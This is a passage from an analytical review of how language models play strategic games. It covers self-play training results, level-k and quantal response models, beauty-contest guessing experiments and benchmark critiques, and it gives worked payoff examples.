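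The model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, then trained by self-play. With hundreds of variants, SPIRAL's running averages are unreliable because the model rarely returns to the same one. GAMESMITH therefore plays each selected variant five times and scores each result against a baseline, which is the average of two estimates of the expected result. One is the average of the other four results from the same seat, and the other is a prediction from the variant's rules and size, fitted to earlier games. If the four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 before a further adjustment for the strength of the current position. In a test with a frozen model, the combined estimate had a mean squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for the four-game average alone and 0.13 for the prediction alone.

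The researchers measured playing strength on 54 held-out variants from 18 families. The opponent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The table shows the share of best-of-three series each model won.

| Training | Card games | Grid games | Negotiation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's games, imitation only | 34.1% | 12.8% | 32.7% | 26.7% |
| SPIRAL's games, then self-play | 36.2% | 18.4% | 51.0% | 33.5% |
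| GAMESMITH's games, imitation only | 40.1% | 36.8% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GAMESMITH's games, then self-play | 40.7% | 40.6% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

The two imitation-only models had the same teacher and the same amount of training text, so the 13-point gap between them comes from the choice of games. But the GAMESMITH model had trained on other variants from all 18 families, while the SPIRAL model had trained on games from at most three. A third of the test variants were also games from the GAMESMITH model's training with different symbols or layout. The comparison therefore shows that training on close relatives of the test games helps, but it is little evidence of how GAMESMITH's training would carry over to a new family.

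Most of the test families were new to the SPIRAL model. Self-play raised its negotiation score from 33 to 51 percent, even though at least three of the four negotiation families were unfamiliar. This may be the best evidence of transfer in the study, and it comes from the baseline method. Self-play added only 2.8 points to the GAMESMITH model's overall score, a gain that could be due to chance with 702 series. Even the best model lost more series than it won against an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

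The model's results in the same game also continued to vary when the game's symbols changed. If the model ignored such changes, the variance in its average results between presentations of one game would be zero. The researchers' estimate of this variance fell from 0.70 to 0.50 early in training and then stayed there.

### Gains in mathematics are a different matter

All four studies also report better scores on mathematics and general reasoning as their main result. A mathematics problem has no opponent, so such gains don't show that a model has become better at strategy.

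In GAMESMITH's most direct test of variety, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed and increased the number of game families from 4 to 23. The average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 59.1 to 63.5 percent, with the largest gain between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families, scores stopped improving after about 1,000 recorded games. Variety seems to matter more than quantity on these benchmarks, but the researchers didn't measure how playing strength in new families changes with the number of training families.

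Most of the improvement on the same benchmarks came from copying a stronger model's reasoning rather than from the games themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.5 percent before training and 62.5 percent after imitating the teacher's play in GAMESMITH's games. Imitating the same teacher's answers to ordinary logic and mathematics problems raised the score to 60.8 percent. The study did not make this comparison for playing strength, so training on ordinary problems might also have improved the model's play in the held-out games.

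### Strategy or better habits of play?

Liu and colleagues argue that games teach general reasoning habits. They used GPT-4.1 to label the trained model's reasoning in 290 Kuhn poker games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the answers, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of the games and 28 percent of the answers. The model used similar methods in poker and mathematics, but these figures don't show that it learned them from poker. The researchers also didn't label its reasoning in the unseen games, where any strategic transfer would have to appear.

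Some of the habits aren't even good poker. In an example of "pattern recognition", the model infers that its opponent probably has strong cards or bluffs a lot, because the opponent held a king in both previous rounds. The deal is random, so the earlier kings don't help predict the next card. The model then considers bluffing with a jack to exploit the opponent's habit of calling, but bluffing is a bad idea against a player who calls often.

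Learning to make legal moves explains at least part of the improvement. Before training, SPIRAL's games lasted an average of 1.7 moves, although nobody can win tic-tac-toe in fewer than five. The base model also won less often than a random player in both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Most of its games probably ended with an illegal or unreadable move. In MARSHAL, such a move ended the game and carried a 10-point penalty, while no game result was worth more than 4 points. In GAMESMITH's test, the SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or exceeding the length limit. Those losses must account for some of its deficit there.

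Learning to make legal moves can't fully explain the models' improvement at the games they trained on. Between step 128 and the end of SPIRAL's training, the average game length rose only from 7.6 to 9.6 moves, while the win rate against Gemini rose from 29 to 67 percent. The paper gives no similar breakdown for unseen games.

Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation. SPIRAL's model wrote about 4,100 tokens per move before training and 2,000 afterwards, and Yuan and colleagues rewarded shorter replies. Shorter reasoning may have helped, since a model that reaches the length limit while still reasoning never makes its move.

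The four studies report win rates, average rewards and benchmark scores rather than exploitability, although Kuhn poker would make it easy to measure. The game has only 12 situations in which a player must choose, so researchers could estimate the model's probabilities in each and calculate exactly how much a best-responding opponent would gain. They could then cut the bet from one chip to half a chip, which raises the equilibrium rate at which the second player calls with a queen from one in three to three in five. A model that had learned to reason about betting should adjust, while one that had only learned good habits for the original game would keep calling at the old rate.

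## In which directions does play depart from equilibrium, and why?

In many of the departures from equilibrium described in earlier sections, players commit to one action when they should randomize, pursue their own largest payoff, or choose whatever would do best against a random opponent. Economists found similar habits in people decades ago and built two simple models to describe them. Researchers now apply both to language models.

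### A fixed number of steps

In a level-k model, each player reasons a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. The Naive and L2 rules from the payoff-matrix experiments are levels 1 and 2.

In the first section's worked game, Row gets 3 or −1 from the first row and −2 or 1 from the second, and Column loses whatever Row gains. The levels choose as follows:

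| Level | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even mix | Even mix |
| 1 | First row | Second column |
| 2 | Second row | Second column |
| 3 | Second row | First column |
| 4 | First row | First column |

Level 5 is the same as level 1, so further steps repeat the earlier levels. The players never reach the equilibrium, in which Row plays the first row with probability 3/7 and Column plays the first column with probability 2/7.

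In the stag hunt, a level-1 player hunts hare, as the networks that favoured risk-dominant equilibria did. Hare hunting also prevails in models of evolving populations, but for a different reason. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations whose members usually copy what works but occasionally make random mistakes. With the earlier stag hunt's payoffs, a population of stag hunters switches to hare after just over a quarter of its members do so by mistake, while the reverse switch takes mistakes by more than three quarters. If mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends most of its time hunting hare.

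### Better actions are likelier

Quantal response drops the assumption that players always choose the best action. If *U*(*a*) is the average payoff a player expects from action *a*, the usual logit formula gives the probability of choosing it as

P(*a*) = exp(*λU*(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(*λU*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the player almost always picks the best action. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, both players choose by this formula and correctly anticipate each other's probabilities.

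In the worked game, let *p* be the probability of the first row and *q* that of the first column. The first row earns Row 7*q* − 2 more than the second, and the first column earns Column 3 − 7*p* more than the second. The formula then becomes

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*λ*(7*q* − 2))) and *q* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*λ*(3 − 7*p*))).

| Precision *λ* | Row plays first row | Column plays first column |
|---|---|---|
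| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Very large | 0.43 | 0.29 |

In this model, more precision does eventually lead to the Nash equilibrium. The model also predicts that players make mistakes less often when those mistakes reduce their payoff more, whereas a level-k player makes the same choice whether the alternative is slightly or much worse. Both models can predict that players in matching pennies favour the action that could win their own large prize, so this tendency alone can't show which model is right.

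### The estimated depth of 22 language models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined the two ideas. They had 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 play 13 one-shot games 30 times each. These included competitive games, stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas and games in which a player doesn't know the other's type. For each model and game, they treated the answers as coming from a mixture of reasoning levels and estimated the average level, *τ*. They set precision at level *k* to *γk*, where *γ* captures the influence of the game itself.

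The table shows *τ* for five of the models.

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game | Mixed-motive game, high punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| Granite 3.1 (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 3.52 |

In 11 of the 13 games, one of the first three models had the highest estimated depth of reasoning, sometimes in a tie. But none of the three had a high estimate in every game, and a very small Granite model had the highest in the basic mixed-motive game.

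Such results suggest that *τ* measures more than reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response at every level from 1 upwards, so a model that cooperates on purpose will look as if it hardly reasons at all. This may explain o1's score of 0.14. A small model that happens to prefer the label of the defecting action will look like a deep reasoner. In matching pennies, a perfect player randomises evenly, so it looks like a level-0 player.

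The "high punishment" context, which presumably makes mutual defection worse, lowered the estimate for 21 of the 22 models. Defection is still the best response in a prisoner's dilemma after such a change, so the models may have cooperated more to avoid mutual defection.

Jia and colleagues also asked 13 of the models to think step by step. DeepSeek V3's estimate rose from 0.18 to 3.27 in the basic cooperation game and fell from 3.41 to 0.08 in a signalling game. The researchers conclude that the prompt mainly helps when a model's reasoning is weak. However, low estimates from noisy data tend to rise on a second measurement and high ones tend to fall, so some of this pattern would appear even if the prompt had no effect.

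Giving the models personas also changed the estimates. GPT-4o's estimate was higher with a female persona than with a male one, although the payoffs were the same. Across ten kinds of personal trait and 22 models, a few such differences would arise by chance.

### What will the others guess?

Guessing games, also called beauty contests, separate the levels more clearly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players guess 22.2 and level-3 players guess 14.8. Guesses at higher levels approach the equilibrium, where everyone guesses 0. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often guess at levels 1 and 2.

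*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1 expects an average of 40, and so guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 16 versions of the game taken from experiments with people. Each model answered each version 50 times, with a description of its opponents. The models usually guessed lower than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes this as the models playing "too smart" and losing.

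A player should guess below the average guess, because the target is a fraction of it. The table compares the models' average guesses with the target implied by people's average guess.

| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
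| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Nine of the 20 guesses are above the target, so in those cases the model underestimated how much its opponents would reason. Llama overestimated it every time. In the third row, Claude's guess was only about one point from the target, even though it was nearly nine points below the students' average. The models also adjusted to their opponents. Gemini guessed 24.9 on average against people who scored low on a test of careful thinking, and 0.4 against people who scored high.

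With only two players, a player doesn't need to predict the opponent. Two thirds of the average of *a* and *b* is (*a* + *b*)/3, and the lower of the two numbers is always closer to it. If the guesses are 60 and 30, the target is 30. Guessing 0 therefore never does worse than any other guess, and a higher guess is a mistake. Against economics students, all five models guessed 18 or more on average. None of the 500 answers to the two-player versions explained why 0 is always at least as good, which people often miss too.

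Other studies give mixed evidence. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu) places models between levels 0 and 1, below human subjects, though it began as a 2024 paper and probably used older models. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), newer models played against recorded human guesses, with the averages from earlier rounds available. The best models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 17 percent of sessions. Whether that is a good result depends on how many players were in each group.

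GPT-5.4 won only 8 percent of sessions, less than half as many as GPT-4.1, although it did much better on economics contest questions (95.6 percent correct against 78.4 percent). In a separate test comparing models' opening guesses with people's, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both off by an average of 35.5 points. Always guessing 0 would produce exactly this error if people's guesses averaged 35.5. If that is what happened, these models could identify the equilibrium and chose it even though it was unlikely to win.

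People may also change their play when they know they face a model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that more people chose 0 against language models than against other people, mostly because they expected the models to reason their way to 0. A low guess is therefore a better reply to people who know they face a model than to the people in the older experiments.

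### Replying to a particular depth

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested whether models can match their reasoning to an opponent's. They built games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, and so on in steps of 2 down to 50 at level 10.

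Four models from 2026 first played against opponents whose depth of reasoning was described in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the correct action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the model and game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 percent, mostly because it stopped reasoning one step too early against deeper opponents. Every model was within one level of the right answer at least 80 percent of the time. The models usually worked out each best response correctly, so their errors came mainly from taking the wrong number of steps.

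The models then had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's earlier choices, which a computer generated with some quantal-response noise. With the least noise, accuracy was 81 to 91 percent in the request game, 55 to 66 percent in a five-player version of a similar game, 10 to 18 percent in an auction and below 3 percent in a demand game.

Some of the replies that Zhang and Sarkar count as failures may be good ones. In the demand game, each player demands a number from 1 to 20 and gets it if the two demands add up to no more than 20. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other player gets nothing. A level-0 player demands 20 and a level-1 player demands 19, so Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply to a level-1 opponent. But under their noise formula, that opponent demands 19 about 41 percent of the time, 18 about 24 percent and 17 about 14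 percent. Against that mixture, demanding 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5.

In the request game, by contrast, under the same formula, a level-1 opponent chooses 68 about 96 percent of the time, so the intended reply is best. The models' accuracy was high where the intended reply was good and very low where it was poor. Their average payoffs would show whether they were responding sensibly to the noise or failing to understand the game.

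Other errors are harder to justify. Against the deepest opponents, models usually identified the opponent's level correctly but then played the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials at the least noisy setting.

### Choosing what is best for both

Play can also depart from equilibrium because the players have a different aim. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 high-stakes stories based on six simple games. In one, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Two copies of a model make the choices, and the main score is the share of choices that lead to the highest total payoff. Fifteen models averaged 61 percent, ranging from 33 percent for Qwen3 30B to 87 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

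| Game | Best joint choice | Is the best joint outcome an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | No |
| Chicken | 77% | Sometimes |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 57% | Yes |
| Coordination | 80% | Yes |
| No conflict | 100% | Yes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, this score is nearly the opposite of a test of equilibrium play, which would reverse the positions of Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 98 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 2 percent. In the stag hunt, two copies that both choose the safe option are at an equilibrium but still count as failing. In the battle of the sexes, a score of 47 percent is about what two players would get by each flipping a coin. The 39 percent of choices that fell short therefore include self-interest, caution and failures to coordinate.

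The results depended on how the game was presented. When the stories included explicit numerical payoffs, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the share of best joint choices fell by 10.6 points. With only the payoffs and no story, the models defected in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. Most of them can therefore find the equilibrium action in this game, so the story must change their objective. That isn't necessarily an error, because a war or an election affects many people whose interests don't appear in a two-player payoff table.

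In the coordination games with explicit payoffs, the two copies usually chose the same option, but some of this apparent coordination came from both choosing whichever option was listed first. Shuffling the options lowered their success by 10.5 points.

### One rule for many games

Level-k and quantal response describe a player's behaviour in one game. Another line of theory starts from the fact that players meet too many games to study each one separately, so they treat some alike.

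Larry Samuelson's *Analogies, Adaptation, and Anomalies* (2001) models players who incur a penalty for each extra distinction they make between games. In his main example, one player proposes a split of some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing, so refusing a small offer loses money. But most bargaining continues after a refusal, so a habit of refusing small offers can earn a player more overall, and players may keep the habit even in the rare case where it loses money.

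In Philippe Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (2005), players have coarse expectations. They group situations into classes, learn only the average behaviour of others within each class, and choose the best response to that average. In Friederike Mengel's *Learning Across Games* (2012), players learn the grouping itself along with their actions. Mengel showed that learning across games can destabilise even strict equilibria, where any deviation would lower a player's payoff, and that this can happen when telling games apart takes very little effort.

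A small example shows how these ideas work. Row faces two games with the same payoffs for Row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

In the common game, Column always earns more from Left, so Row should play Top and get 4. In the rare game, Column always earns more from Right, so Row should play Bottom and get 2. Suppose the rare game comes up one time in 100.

1. A Row who always plays Top averages 0.99 × 4 = 3.96.
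2. A Row who tells the games apart averages 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 3.98.
3. Telling them apart therefore gains only 0.02 per game. If checking Column's payoffs costs more than that, the single rule is better overall.
4. In the rare game itself, Row's regret is 2, because Top earns nothing and Bottom would earn 2.

Jehiel's version gives the same result. A Row player who puts both games in one class expects Left 99 percent of the time, so Top seems to yield 3.96 and Bottom 1.01. The gain from telling the games apart would grow in proportion to the rare game's frequency. If checking reduced Row's payoff by 0.1 per game, it would be worthwhile once the rare game made up more than 5 percent of all games.

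Training a neural network on average reward can have a similar effect to penalizing each distinction it makes between games, even without an explicit penalty. Training only weakly favors a change that raises average reward by 0.02. The theory therefore predicts the worst play in games that were rare in training and look like common ones.

### Do richer training and reasoning remove the problem?

An obvious objection is that modern systems don't need such shortcuts. A network can train on so many games that even unusual kinds appear often, and a language model can work through an unfamiliar game step by step instead of treating it like a familiar one.

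The best evidence on training comes from Condorelli and Furlan. Their networks played games with only a mixed equilibrium badly after seeing few of them in training, as the theory predicts, but played them well after training on every kind of game, as the reply predicts.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because some games are harder to learn than others that appear equally often. Among random 2×2 games, one in eight has only a mixed equilibrium and one in eight has two pure equilibria, yet even networks trained on the full range of games did worse on those with only a mixed equilibrium.

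For language models, the evidence is less direct, because nobody outside the developers knows how often each kind of game appears in their training text. Some of their behaviour looks like a shared rule, such as cooperation that depends on the word "Cooperate". Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found another example in a ten-round game where four players choose how much to put in a shared pot. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes contributed a steady or rising amount. They gave more when the game had no fixed end, but did not cut back when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that they recall behaviour suited to a general type of game instead of working out the particular one. These models all come from one family released in 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

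Explicit reasoning helps in some cases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra used it to derive the equilibrium of an invented card game. But DeepSeek R1 still misplayed rock-paper-scissors when the rules were reversed, and several models calculated a mixed equilibrium and then chose a single action instead of randomizing. Reasoning can remove the need for analogy, but a model must still reject the familiar answer when it doesn't apply and then act on its calculation.

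A fairly simple test would be to train copies of one model on games like the two in the example, varying only how often the rare one appears. If errors in the rare game fell as it became more common, and reasoning removed those that remained, the results would support both the theory and the reply. If errors persisted when the games were equally common, something other than rarity would have to be causing them.
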